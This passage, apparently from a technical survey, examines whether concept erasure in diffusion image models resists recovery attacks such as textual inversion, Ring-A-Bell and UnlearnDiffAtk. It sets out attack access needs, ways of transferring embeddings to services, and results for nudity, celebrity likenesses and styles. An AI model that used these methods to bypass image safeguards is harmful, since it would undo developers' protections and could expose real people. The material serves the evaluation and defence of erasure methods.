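In the two-dimensional example, by contrast, "remapping" is accurate. The input (2, −1) restores "church" in the edited model, but given the same input, the original model returns (2, −1), an exaggerated "church" with "castle" subtracted. Embeddings should therefore transfer less well from models with edited text matrices. The sample images cover four methods, but not UCE, the clearest case of such editing.

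Nguyen and colleagues found a case where transfer failed. They trained a version of SuMa that changes only the key and value matrices, without the concept-ablation loss that normally accompanies the edit. The attack still recovered people's likenesses from this version, with success rates between 57% and 73% for three celebrities, but the learned embeddings did not produce those likenesses in the original model. Their main text describes this failure as general, while the supplement says it occurred only for likenesses.

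An embedding can fail to transfer between the edited and original models even if the attack did not build the likeness anew from what the edited model could still produce. The two-dimensional example behaves in a similar way without any new learning, because editing the text matrices changes how the model responds to each vector. Successful transfer does not prove that the concept survived either, because an embedding that assembled Van Gogh's style from swirling brushstrokes and strong blues and yellows would work in both models, since both can produce those features. Transfer is better evidence about which inputs an erasure affected than about whether the concept survived it.

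### How far the controls go

The best control would be to train Stable Diffusion again without any images of the concept and run the same attack on the new model. Its success rate would show how much textual inversion can achieve with related knowledge alone, and only a higher rate on the erased model would be evidence that the concept had remained. Fuchi and Takagi argue that a retrained model is the proper standard for erasure, but they could not afford to train one. They add that nobody outside OpenAI could reproduce the text encoder, because its training data are not public.

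Pham and colleagues' MNIST experiment is a small version of this control, and its size probably favors their conclusion. A model trained on only nine digits has few parts from which to build a 0. A version of Stable Diffusion trained without churches would still have been trained on castles, town halls and bell towers, so it might be much better at building a church. We therefore cannot tell from the MNIST result how much of the 60.1% average recovery from ESD comes from concepts that remained in the model and how much from building them out of other parts.

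Textual inversion had a success rate of only 3.21% after STEREO jointly erased three embeddings. If textual inversion could teach a missing concept to any working image generator, it should have succeeded here too. This is evidence against the idea that the recovered concept comes mainly from the example images. The evidence is weaker because STEREO also lowers image quality, and a damaged model may be harder to teach as well as harder to attack.

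How much the objection matters depends on the claim being tested. A recovered concept refutes Gandikota and colleagues' claim that users cannot circumvent ESD, whether the embedding found the concept or helped to rebuild it. The claim that the concept is gone from the weights is harder to test. For UCE, the algebra is a strong reason to reject it whenever $M$ is invertible. When fine-tuning methods are used to erase a broad category of object, retained knowledge is the more likely explanation, because a single embedding yields hundreds of varied and recognizable examples. The evidence for retained knowledge is weakest for a particular painter's style, which a model might approximate by combining similar styles it can still produce. Lu and colleagues accordingly treat textual inversion as only one of several probes for remaining knowledge.

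## What access does the attack need, and does it work on newer models?

An attacker needs the erased model's weights to run concept inversion on it, because each step traces an error back through the denoiser and the text encoder. Someone who can only use a company's website can learn an embedding on a similar public model and hope it transfers. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, transfer works much less often than searching on the erased model directly, but still often enough to matter. Researchers have mostly tried other attacks on newer models, such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, so it is unclear how well learned embeddings work on them.

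### Open weights, uploaded embeddings and typed text

An attacker with the weights can run the attack as Pham and colleagues did, but can also retrain the model. In *Concept Score Relearning*, Tae, Zhang and colleagues (2026) retrained Stable Diffusion 1.4 in about 2.4 minutes and Flux in about 5 minutes, using one GPU.

Some erasure methods edit only the text encoder, so their protection depends on where a service lets uploaded embeddings enter the model. An uploaded token embedding still passes through the edited encoder, but an uploaded encoded prompt skips it and goes straight to the original denoiser. *Rethinking the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure and a New Method* (2025) points out that some encoded prompt is therefore guaranteed to produce the concept. Even so, the paper's searches were not consistently more successful against these methods than against methods that edit the denoiser.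 An attacker could avoid the search by running the erased concept's name, for example "church", through the original public encoder and uploading the result.

Against a service that accepts only typed text, the attacker has to use hard prompts. UnlearnDiffAtk needs the erased model's weights to find them. *Probing Unlearned Diffusion Models* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2024) notes that Ring-A-Bell, another hard-prompt attack, needs only a text encoder. Ring-A-Bell encodes pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, averages the differences, and adds the average to the encoding of an ordinary prompt. It then searches for real tokens that produce a similar encoding.

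### Five kinds of input compared

*M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao et al., 2025) compared all of these inputs on the same concepts, the ten classes of the CIFAR-10 image dataset, such as airplane, cat and truck. It used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and three erasure methods: ESD, UCE and Receler, which includes adversarial prompts in its training.

For each class, Weng and colleagues combined five short prompts with 30 random seeds to generate 150 images from the original model. They ran textual inversion on each image separately, for 1,500 steps, and inserted the learned word into the same prompt templates. They used GroundingDINO, which detects objects named in a text prompt, to check whether the new images showed the class. The table gives the share that did, averaged over the ten classes. For the original model, prompted with the class name, the share was 96.1%.

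| Input | What the attacker used to find it | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class name | – | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Ring-A-Bell prompt | A text encoder | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Learned embedding | The erased model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Learned embedding | The original model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Learned embedding, noisy reference images | The original model | 74.0% | 54.2% | 15.1% |

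With white-box access, the attack made models erased with ESD and UCE generate the erased concepts nearly as often as the original model. Receler resisted the attack better on average, but the erased concept still appeared in anywhere from 18.0% of images for birds to 92.0% for dogs. When the prompt simply named dogs, they appeared in only 2.0% of Receler's images, so a developer who tested only with the name would have thought the erasure almost perfect.

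White-box access is realistic when a model's weights are released, and ESD's developers claimed that its edited weights were safe to distribute. The white-box rates are the relevant ones for a model released this way. Weng and colleagues call such access "rarely realistic", which is true of a company's private service.

Surrogate embeddings, learned on the original model, succeeded less than half as often on average, but their success varied widely. Against UCE, they recovered automobiles in 92.0% of images but airplanes in only 7.3%, while the word "airplane" itself produced airplanes in 36.0%. Against Receler, they were slightly less effective than the class names.

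Ring-A-Bell's prompts recovered more erased content from ESD than ordinary surrogate embeddings did, and about as much from UCE. A company that used ESD would therefore have gained little by refusing uploaded embeddings if it still accepted arbitrary text.

Adding noise to the reference images made the surrogate attack much stronger. Weng and colleagues randomly changed each pixel by up to 8 levels, presumably out of 255, before learning the embedding. Against ESD, the recovery rate for birds rose from 15.3% to 88.0%. The noise did not help with every class. Against UCE, the rate for ships fell from 70.0% to 59.3%. Weng and colleagues suggest that the noise makes the embedding drift in meaning, but they did not measure the drift.

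### What an embedding learned from one image can show

Pham and colleagues fitted a single embedding to 30 photographs of churches, so the search mainly favored what the photographs had in common. An embedding fitted to one picture of a truck can also encode its colors, viewpoint and background. The model may then generate a similar scene that includes a truck, even if the embedding doesn't represent trucks in general.

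All the class-by-class rates for learned embeddings are multiples of 1/150, which suggests that each embedding was tested on only one image. If so, the 91.1% for ESD is the share of embeddings that worked once, and it doesn't measure how reliably any one of them would work with other prompts and other starting noise. By contrast, Pham and colleagues tested the church embedding on 500 images.

The reference images also came from Stable Diffusion 1.4 itself, so they showed things the original model could draw. Photographs from elsewhere might be harder to match. Testing the surrogate embeddings on the original model as a control would have shown how often they fail without any erasure.

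These differences may help explain why M-ErasureBench's white-box rates are so much higher than Pham and colleagues' averages of 60.1% for ESD and 59.4% for UCE. The scoring probably contributes too, because GroundingDINO only has to find the named object somewhere in the picture, while Pham and colleagues' classifier had to score the right class above 999 others. M-ErasureBench's comparison between kinds of access is more reliable, because Weng and colleagues used the same classes and detector throughout.

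### Finding a surrogate embedding that transfers

Han and colleagues investigated why surrogate embeddings often fail. When they plotted embeddings of one famous person's likeness learned on the original model and on four erased models, each model's embeddings formed a separate cluster. Their explanation is that an embedding learned on the original model stays close to the concept's own token embedding, the region that erasure methods target. This may also be why noisy reference images help, since an embedding that has to account for the noise may end up farther from that token embedding.

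To find embeddings that transfer better, Han and colleagues alternate between searching and erasing on their own copy of the original model. They first learn an embedding $v$ in the usual way. Then they fine-tune the copy to ignore it, by minimizing

$$\big\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,c(y,v),t)-\mathrm{sg}\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c(y),t)\big]\big\rVert_2^2,$$

where $c(y)$ encodes the same sentence as $c(y,v)$ but without the placeholder, and sg again marks the prediction that stays fixed. The copy learns to treat the placeholder as if it weren't there. (They could have trained the copy to predict the noise badly whenever the placeholder appears, but this would have damaged its other images.) The next search has to find an embedding that the copy has not yet learned to ignore, which pushes it farther from the ordinary word.

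After several rounds, the attacker has a series of candidates to try on the real target. Nguyen and colleagues used a similar cycle to study how many embeddings a concept has. Han and colleagues report that their embeddings restored concepts after several erasure methods, without access to the erased weights or knowledge of which method the developer had used.

The attacker still needs a public model that closely resembles the target. A learned token embedding works only with the text encoder it was trained with, so the attack would be much harder against a company that trained its own encoder and kept it private.

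### What is different about newer models

Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) still uses a U-Net as its denoiser but has two text encoders. Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 and Flux replace the U-Net with a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and use T5, a text encoder from Google, alongside CLIP.

They also have a different training target. Tae and colleagues describe it for Flux. The noisy latent is a simple mixture, $z_s=(1-s)z_0+s\epsilon$, where $z_0$ is the clean latent and $s$ is the noise level, between 0 and 1. The model predicts the velocity $\epsilon-z_0$, which is the direction from the picture to the noise. Concept inversion carries over directly:

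$$\min_v\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\big\lVert u_{\theta'}\big(z_s,c(y,v),s\big)-(\epsilon-z_0)\big\rVert_2^2\Big],$$

where $u_{\theta'}$ is the erased model's velocity prediction. The placeholder needs a separate vector for each text encoder, and the one for T5 has 4,096 numbers instead of 768. That is still a small search. The larger cost is tracing the error back through the denoiser, which by Tae and colleagues' figures has about 11.9 billion weights in Flux, around 14 times as many as in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

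In *Erased, But Not Forgotten*, Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2025) give reasons why older attacks should transfer poorly to Flux. One is that T5 represents whole sentences, and its embeddings of single words are less informative. When they computed Ring-A-Bell's direction for nudity, the nearest words in CLIP's vocabulary were related to nudity, but the nearest in T5's were "matter", "taking" and "according". Another is that optimizing one hard prompt on Flux can take more than 20 minutes, because each step involves tens of thousands of vocabulary entries. Both problems come from searching among real words, which concept inversion doesn't do.

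Flux has no separate cross-attention layers, since text and image share the same attention. Jiang and colleagues found that erasure methods on Flux nevertheless work by reducing attention from the image to the concept's tokens. A learned embedding is a different token, so the edit might not affect it. This gives some reason to expect concept inversion to work on Flux, but they did not test this prediction.

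Before testing recovery on a newer model, researchers need to check that the erasure worked there. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reports that the erasure method UCE raised the share of images without the named concept from 14.2% to 68.7% on Stable Diffusion 1.4. On Stable Diffusion 3, it raised that share only from 31.4% to 35.1%, so an attack would have little to recover. Another erasure method, ESD, reached 95.8% on Stable Diffusion 3, but the average CLIP score on ordinary prompts fell from 25.4 to 21.4.

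### Attacks on Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5

Jiang and colleagues' attack, ReFlux, trains a 3.57-megabyte add-on that changes how Flux's attention layers process text. Because this changes the model's weights, which Pham and colleagues' rules forbid, recovering a concept is weaker evidence that it was still in the erased model. Jiang and colleagues also ran several prompt attacks for comparison, but they didn't test a learned embedding.

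Tae and colleagues also change the weights. Their attack, CSR, reverses the idea behind ESD by training the erased model to predict what the original model predicts without a prompt, plus three times the change that adding the concept word makes to that prediction. Because the original model supplies the concept during training, the result cannot show whether the erased model had kept it. Anyone able to run this attack already has an unerased model that can generate the concept.

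Both teams tested whether they could recover Picasso's style on Flux with 50 prompts, and counted a success when a classifier covering 129 artists ranked Picasso in its top three. EraseAnything is an erasure method designed for Flux, and P4D is another hard-prompt attack.

| Attack | After ESD, Jiang and colleagues | After ESD, Tae and colleagues | After EraseAnything, Jiang and colleagues | After EraseAnything, Tae and colleagues |
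|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 12% | 14% | 12% |
| P4D | 84% | 38% | 50% | 50% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 82% | 24% | 62% | 68% |
| ReFlux | 90% | 6% | 74% | 16% |
| CSR | – | 44% | – | 90% |

The teams agree closely on how often the style appeared without an attack, but for ReFlux after ESD, Jiang and colleagues report 90% and the other team reports 6%. Each team got the best results with its own attack. The difference between the ReFlux figures probably comes from how the teams set up the attacks and the erased models, so a single low figure on Flux is poor evidence that an erasure is robust. The measure is also lenient. When Jiang and colleagues required Picasso to be the classifier's first choice, ReFlux's rate fell from 90% to 30%.

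Jiang and colleagues claim that older attacks perform poorly on Flux, but their results support this better for Ring-A-Bell than for UnlearnDiffAtk. After erasure with EraseAnything, UnlearnDiffAtk raised the recognition of everyday things such as cars and soccer from 25.4% to 92.8%, close to ReFlux's 95.3%. However, they note that UnlearnDiffAtk's images were often corrupted.

*TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) edits only the text encoders. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, it reduced the average rate at which a detector found nudity from 42.8% to 7.5% across three sets of adversarial prompts. These results are relevant to a service that accepts only text, but they do not cover learned embeddings.

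Other work from 2026 also tests recovery less thoroughly than erasure. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* tests erasure on five models, including SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux, but its main comparison of attacks uses only Stable Diffusion 1.4, and none of the five attacks is concept inversion. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026) includes concept inversion, but its experiments on Flux and SDXL measure how well the method suppresses a concept, not whether an attacker can recover it.

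Learned-embedding tests are still common on older models, though their settings vary. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) learned a new vector on each erased model and placed it in front of the test prompts. *TINA* used 1,000 steps and a learning rate of 0.005, the same settings Pham and colleagues used for objects.

*To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026), which tests a defence on Stable Diffusion 1.4, also reports 1,000 steps, but with a learning rate of 0.000002, 2,500 times smaller. With Adam, a common optimizer for textual inversion, each number in the embedding would move by only about 0.002 over the whole search. If the printed learning rate is correct, a model could pass this test only because the embedding had barely changed.

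## Why did defences trained on adversarial prompts still fail?

After researchers showed that attacks could recover erased concepts, several defences ran an attack during erasure and trained the model against whatever it found. These defences made hard prompts much less successful. Concept inversion still recovered many of the concepts, most likely because the searches used in training covered only a small part of the space that concept inversion can search.

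### The training loop

The technique is called adversarial training and comes from work on image classifiers. For concept erasure, it alternates between two steps:

1. Keep the model's weights fixed and search for an input that makes the model draw the erased concept.
2. Keep that input fixed and update the weights so that it no longer works.

The developer then searches again, because other inputs may still work. Each search is a small attack, and the developer has to run hundreds or thousands of them. Running Pham and colleagues' full 1,000-step attack before each of 1,000 weight updates would take a million steps, so developers use much shorter searches. Most also restrict which inputs the search can try.

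### A small region around the concept's name

RACE, the defence that Kim, Min and Yang (2024), in *R.A.C.E*, propose, starts from a model erased with ESD. Its search adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the encoded name $c$ of the concept:

$$\min_{|\delta_i|\le 0.1}\;\big\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t,\,c+\delta,\,t)\big\rVert_2^2.$$

This is the loss that concept inversion uses, but no number in the encoded text may change by more than 0.1, and each search uses one noisy latent at one timestep. After ten search steps, the program updates the weights so that $c+\delta$ leads to the noise prediction that ESD prescribes for the concept's name. It makes 2,000 updates for an object and 3,000 for a style.

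In the tests Kim and colleagues used to choose their settings, even this restricted search recovered churches 86% of the time with a limit of 0.1 and 90% with a limit of 0.2. They kept the smaller limit because a larger one might damage the model's other images.

The region is small, though. If the numbers in an encoded word are typically about 1 in size, changing each by 0.1 leaves a cosine similarity of at least 0.995 to the original. After concept ablation, Nguyen and colleagues found working embeddings whose similarity to the old ones was only 0.3 to 0.4. They measured token embeddings, before the text encoder, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the difference is very large.

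### Learned vectors next to the name

AdvUnlearn comes from some of the researchers who built UnlearnDiffAtk. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, write the loop as one optimization problem inside another:

$$\min_{\theta'}\;\ell_{\mathrm{ESD}}(\theta',c^*)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde c}\big\lVert\epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t,\tilde c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta}(z_t,\tilde c,t)\big\rVert_2^2,$$

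$$\text{where}\quad c^*=\arg\min_{c'}\;\mathbb{E}\big\lVert\epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t,c',t)-\epsilon_{\theta}(z_t,c,t)\big\rVert_2^2.$$

The second line is the attack, which looks for an input $c'$ that makes the erased model predict what the original model predicts for the concept's name $c$. The first line applies ESD's training loss $\ell_{\mathrm{ESD}}$ to that input and penalizes any change in the predictions for ordinary prompts $\tilde c$, with a weight of $\gamma$. The ordinary prompts come from a list of 243, such as "a photo of" some everyday object, from which a language model has removed anything related to the erased concept.

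The penalty preserves utility but weakens the defence. For nudity, adversarial training without the penalty reduced UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate from 73.24% to 43.48%, but FID worsened from 18.18 to 26.48. With the penalty, FID recovered to 19.88, but the attack succeeded 64.79% of the time. Zhang and colleagues did much better by training the text encoder instead of the denoiser, which gave a success rate of 21.13% and an FID of 19.34.

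AdvUnlearn's search learns one new vector and places it in front of the concept's name. It starts the vector at random and adjusts it in 30 small steps before each of the 1,000 weight updates. The vector could in principle end up anywhere, but it moves only a little in 30 small steps, and the name always remains in the prompt.

*Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) also keeps the concept's name in its adversarial prompts. It leaves the denoiser's weights unchanged and inserts small modules, called erasers, after the cross-attention layers. The erasers have 0.37% as many weights as the denoiser. They learn to remove the concept from the picture as it forms, and a penalty discourages them from changing areas where the concept does not appear. Training alternates between updating the erasers and learning vectors that bring the concept back when joined to its encoded name.

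Huang and colleagues tested the result with prompts that describe an object without necessarily naming it, such as "stealth bomber" for an airplane. A detector found the erased object in 17.6% of images when training included the learned vectors, compared with 26.3% when it didn't. But anyone with the model's files can delete the erasers and restore the original model.

### Inputs calculated with a formula

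RECE, Gong and colleagues' extension of UCE, finds a vector that restores the concept without a step-by-step search. After each edit of the cross-attention matrices, it calculates this vector with the ridge formula described earlier, erases it with another UCE edit, and repeats. Each round therefore covers one vector at the text encoder's output, plus whatever else the edit happens to affect.

The earlier two-dimensional example shows why repeated edits may not be enough. After the first edit, "church" produced (0.5, 0.5), and the input (2, −1) restored the concept. Suppose the next edit also sends (2, −1) to (0.5, 0.5) and still preserves "castle". "Church" now produces (0.25, 0.75), but the input (4, −3) restores the concept. After another round, (8, −7) restores it. In this example, each round moves the restoring input farther away but doesn't remove it. A distant input may be hard to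 reach through a real text encoder, so the extra rounds may still help in practice.

### What the defences gained against typed prompts

*Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Yin, Tian and colleagues, 2025) compared these defences with its own, S-GRACE, which also trains the model against inputs that recover the concept. The table shows how often UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with 50 prompts for each concept. On the original model, the attack succeeded every time and FID was 14.05.

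| Method | Church | Parachute | Van Gogh | FID after erasing parachute | Training time, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 68% | 60% | 36% | 17.79 | 40 |
| RECE | 54% | 40% | 64% | 14.76 | Under 1 |
| RACE | 38% | 38% | 4% | 19.93 | 72 |
| Receler | 6% | 36% | 0% | 14.85 | 90 |
| AdvUnlearn | 6% | 14% | 2% | 14.85 | 1,170 |
| S-GRACE | 4% | 0% | 0% | 15.79 | 4 |

Most of these are large improvements over ESD. RECE did worse than ESD on Van Gogh, but it is fairer to compare it with UCE, the method it builds on. Zhang and colleagues measured 96% for UCE.

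An ordinary user of a website could not run UnlearnDiffAtk, so Ring-A-Bell better reflects the risk there. It recovered churches 30% of the time after ESD, 8% after either RACE or AdvUnlearn, and never after RECE, Receler or S-GRACE. These defences are a real improvement for a company that keeps its weights private and accepts only typed text.

The gains were smaller for broad categories. For violence, RACE reduced UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate only from 79% to 68%. Kim and colleagues suggest that the word "violence" describes the images poorly, so a search around that word misses much of what it should cover.

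RACE also did the most damage to other images. After RACE erased parachutes, a classifier recognized the other objects tested in 41% of images, compared with 57% after ESD alone. When Kim and colleagues extended RACE to related words such as "nude" while erasing nudity, UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate fell only from 47% to 46%, and FID worsened from 25.16 to 30.97.

### What concept inversion recovered

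The papers on RACE and Receler do not test concept inversion. Kim and colleagues mention the attack but focus on text prompts, because most commercial services accept only those. Nguyen and colleagues tested RACE and AdvUnlearn against both kinds of attack when they evaluated SuMa.

The researchers erased ten concepts, one at a time, from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5: three objects or animals, three celebrities, three individual characters, and Van Gogh's style. For RACE and AdvUnlearn, they used the public code and the recommended settings. For each erased model, they learned an embedding and generated 200 images with the prompt "A photo of a" followed by the placeholder, or a similar prompt for the painting style. For UnlearnDiffAtk, they ran the public code on the same models.

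Nguyen and colleagues used ResNet-50 to check for the objects, the GIPHY detector for the celebrities, and a classifier trained on paintings for the style. No suitable classifier existed for the characters, so they asked LLaVA-7B, a model that answers questions about images, whether the character was present. The table gives their results for three of the concepts on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Concept | Model | Name in the prompt | UnlearnDiffAtk | Concept inversion |
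|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mickey Mouse | Original | 96% | 94% | 97% |
| Mickey Mouse | RACE | 0% | 7% | 97% |
| Mickey Mouse | AdvUnlearn | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| English springer | Original | 86% | 76% | 86% |
| English springer | RACE | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| English springer | AdvUnlearn | 0% | 17% | 83% |
| One celebrity | Original | 91% | 84% | 90% |
| One celebrity | RACE | 6% | 49% | 76% |
| One celebrity | AdvUnlearn | 2% | 54% | 66% |

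(The supplement's text mentions a problem with AdvUnlearn on Mickey Mouse when the prompt names the character, but its table lists a 12% failure under R2D2 instead.)

For Mickey Mouse, concept inversion worked as well on the defended models as on the original. LLaVA detected Mickey Mouse in only 3% of cases when UnlearnDiffAtk attacked AdvUnlearn, so lenient judging by LLaVA cannot explain the gap between the two attacks. The gap was much smaller for the celebrity, mainly because the defences were worse at stopping hard prompts. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the subtlety of facial features.

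The averages for the four kinds of concept show the same pattern. Compared with the original model, RACE and AdvUnlearn lowered UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate by between 34 and 91 percentage points, but lowered concept inversion's by at most 14. Even that reduction may not come from adversarial training. Concept inversion had a 77% success rate for the same celebrity against concept ablation, which does not use adversarial training, and about the same rate against RACE. Nguyen and colleagues did not include ESD alone, which would have been the best baseline for both defences.

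### How large is the gap for AdvUnlearn?

Zhang and colleagues had already run concept inversion on AdvUnlearn, and it worked much less well than in Nguyen and colleagues' tests. It recovered Van Gogh's style 28% of the time, compared with 83%, and garbage trucks 44% of the time, compared with 68%. In both studies, learned embeddings beat hard prompts by a wide margin. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the hard-prompt attack UnlearnDiffAtk recovered Van Gogh's style only 2% of the time and garbage trucks only 8% of the time.

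Differences in the prompts may explain some of the disagreement. Nguyen and colleagues used a short sentence with almost no content besides the placeholder. Zhang and colleagues put the learned embedding into their ordinary test prompts, where other words also influenced the image.

The amount of training may also have differed. Nguyen and colleagues list a training time of 15 minutes for AdvUnlearn, while Yin and colleagues list 1,170 minutes. Zhang and colleagues report 78.57 seconds per update, or about 1,310 minutes for 1,000 updates, which is close to Yin and colleagues' figure. If Nguyen and colleagues trained for only 15 minutes, they attacked a weaker version of the defence. But their version held UnlearnDiffAtk to a 3% success rate on Van Gogh, almost the same as in Zhang and colleagues' test, so it cannot have been much weaker against hard prompts.

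### Why the protection did not carry over

Nguyen and colleagues say that RACE and AdvUnlearn fail because they train against the kind of tokens that UnlearnDiffAtk finds, which do not fully represent the concept. It is plausible that these tokens are incomplete, but the description of the training is inaccurate. RACE, AdvUnlearn and Receler all search among continuous vectors, as concept inversion does. Training on vectors instead of words is therefore not enough, and the defence also depends on which vectors are searched and how thoroughly.

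All three defences search close to the concept's name or keep the name in the input. UnlearnDiffAtk's prompts still contain the name too, so the training resembles the test. Concept inversion can leave the name out altogether. Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of using the learned vector when training AdvUnlearn to erase nudity:

- Placing it in front of the name held UnlearnDiffAtk to 21.13%.
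- Replacing the name with it gave 36.63%.
- Adding it to the name's embedding gave 45.07%.

They chose to put the adversarial tokens in front of the prompt, which is reasonable if the aim is to stop UnlearnDiffAtk, since that attack does the same. But replacing the concept's name is closer to what concept inversion does, and they did not report how that version performs against concept inversion.

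Yin and colleagues focus on how thorough the search for attacks is. They ran ten-step searches on three partly erased models, using 100, ten or one noisy examples in total, and generated images from the resulting embeddings. The images' average CLIP score, which measures how well they match a description of the concept, was 26.22 with 100 examples, 24.97 with ten and 23.79 with one. By their account, AdvUnlearn resamples at every step, while RACE uses a single example for the whole search. A defence trained on weak attacks may never encounter the inputs that a more thorough search would find.

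To get more from a single example, S-GRACE adds a term to its search that rewards embeddings whose text encodings are similar to that of the concept's name. It then trains the text encoder to move these embeddings away from the concept, while keeping them close enough to their old meaning that the model draws something related. It also keeps the encodings of a few associated prompts unchanged. The process uses 32 embeddings and takes four minutes.

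The extra term made a large difference against hard prompts. For nudity, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 73.94% of the time without it and 12.68% with it. But Yin and colleagues report that S-GRACE remains vulnerable to concept inversion, which they tested only for nudity:

| Defence | UnlearnDiffAtk | Concept inversion |
|---|---|---|
| RACE | 47.00% | 71.13% |
| AdvUnlearn | 21.13% | 57.75% |
| S-GRACE | 12.68% | 59.86% |

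S-GRACE was clearly better than AdvUnlearn against hard prompts but no better against learned embeddings. This may be partly because the extra term pulls the search back toward the concept's name. Yin and colleagues offer a different explanation, that concept inversion uses far more examples than S-GRACE does.

Receler may be a partial exception to this pattern, since it resisted white-box embeddings better than ESD and UCE did in M-ErasureBench. Neither Nguyen and colleagues nor Yin and colleagues ran concept inversion on Receler or RECE, so it is hard to compare these two with the others.

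A low success rate for hard prompts is therefore poor evidence that a model will resist learned embeddings. To train against learned embeddings, a developer probably has to search as widely and for as long as the attacker does. STEREO comes closer to doing this because it uses concept inversion to find the embeddings it erases. In Yin and colleagues' test, the attack succeeded against STEREO 5.63% of the time.

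## Can a model be made to resist inversion, and at what cost?

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, several methods reduce concept inversion's success rate from around 90% to below 20%, and sometimes below 5%. Most of them work by running the attack and erasing the embeddings it finds. The damage to image quality is harder to establish, because different teams report very different results for the same method.

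### STEREO: search first, then erase once

AdvUnlearn and similar defences run many short searches and update the model after each one. *STEREO* (Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) separates searching from erasing. It first runs full-length attacks to collect embeddings. It then discards the model damaged during this stage, returns to the original, and erases all the collected embeddings together.

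The first stage alternates between two steps:

1. Fine-tune the denoiser for 200 iterations to steer away from the concept's name and from any embeddings found so far. As in ESD, the training target subtracts the concept's contribution from the noise prediction.
2. Freeze the model and run textual inversion for 3,000 steps, using pictures of the concept that the original model generated. Add the resulting embedding to the list.

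Two rounds of STEREO take 6,000 search steps. AdvUnlearn's short searches take more steps in total, but each STEREO search is about as long as a real attack.

The second stage fine-tunes the original denoiser toward a new target, which Srivatsan and colleagues call compositional because it adds and subtracts the contributions of several prompts:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)+(\eta-1)\Big[\Delta_a-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Delta_i\Big].$$

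Here $\Delta_i$ is the contribution of the $i$-th learned embedding, meaning the prediction with it minus the prediction without a prompt. $\Delta_a$ is the contribution of an anchor prompt, $K$ is the number of learned embeddings, and $\eta$ is 2 in the tests, so the factor in front is 1. (The full method also rescales one component of each contribution, which this formula leaves out.)

To erase a parachute, concept ablation would use a harmless substitute as its anchor, whereas STEREO uses a prompt that includes the parachute in a setting, such as "parachute in the sky", so that subtracting the parachute should leave the sky. GPT-4 writes 200 such prompts for each concept, and the program picks one at random at each step.

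Suppose the model, without a prompt, predicts 0.20 for one number in the latent. The anchor prompt "a church beside a frozen lake" adds 0.12, and two learned embeddings for churches add 0.09 and 0.07, or 0.08 on average. The target is 0.20 + 0.12 − 0.08 = 0.24. If the church accounts for 0.08 of the anchor's contribution, the remaining 0.04 comes from the lake. The program trains the model to predict 0.24 when given either the word "church" or one of the learned embeddings.

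Srivatsan and colleagues then attacked the resulting model with concept inversion, using example images not used in training. For the tench, a freshwater fish, the attack's success rate was 97.2% on the original model and 9.78% on STEREO. It stayed above 90% on RACE, RECE and AdvUnlearn. For nudity, they placed the learned embedding in front of 95 prompts, and the detector flagged 4 images from STEREO, compared with 90 from the original model. Yin and colleagues' separate nudity test, mentioned earlier, gave a similar rate.

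The result for Van Gogh's style is weaker, at 17.0%. The attack reached only 68.0% on the original model and 28.0% on ESD, which has no special protection, so it may have been less effective for this concept. The anchors may also suit styles less well. For Van Gogh they were titles such as "Irises by Vincent van Gogh", which are so closely tied to the style that the subtraction may leave some of it behind.

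### Which parts of STEREO matter

Srivatsan and colleagues took the method apart in a series of tests on nudity. The first set replaces or omits the second stage.

| Version | Concept inversion succeeded | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.73% | 14.13 |
| First stage only, after one erasure | 89.47% | 13.37 |
| First stage only, after all rounds | 54.73% | 50.32 |
| Learned embeddings erased with ESD's objective | 35.78% | 38.06 |
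| Learned embeddings erased with concept ablation's objective | 86.31% | 19.85 |
| Full STEREO | 4.21% | 15.07 |

(The paper's main comparison gives STEREO's FID as 15.70.)

General damage to the model cannot explain STEREO's resistance to inversion, although Pham and colleagues suggested that models resist because of such damage. The model with an FID of 50.32 was badly damaged, yet the attack still succeeded more than half the time. STEREO did far less damage, and the attack succeeded far less often against it.

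Resistance also depends on the erasure objective. With the same embeddings, Concept ablation's objective left the model almost as vulnerable as before. STEREO's objective reduced the attack's success rate to 46.31% using only the concept's name. Adding one learned embedding lowered the rate to 8.42%, and adding a second lowered it to 4.21%, a difference of four images out of the 95 tested.

A larger, more varied set of anchor prompts also improved both resistance and image quality. The attack succeeded 41.05% of the time with one anchor, 17.89% with 100, and 4.21% with 200. FID improved from 17.28 to 15.70 over the same range.

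Published results disagree on how much erasing two embeddings helps. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, erasing two with STEREO's second stage barely helped, and a third was needed to stop the attack. The choice of nudity as the concept cannot fully explain the difference, because Srivatsan and colleagues also used two embeddings for tench. Srivatsan and colleagues' embeddings may have captured more of the concept, because they ran each search for 3,000 steps, while Nguyen and colleagues used 500. The two implementations may also differ in other ways.

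### SuMa: moving a concept to its nearest neighbor

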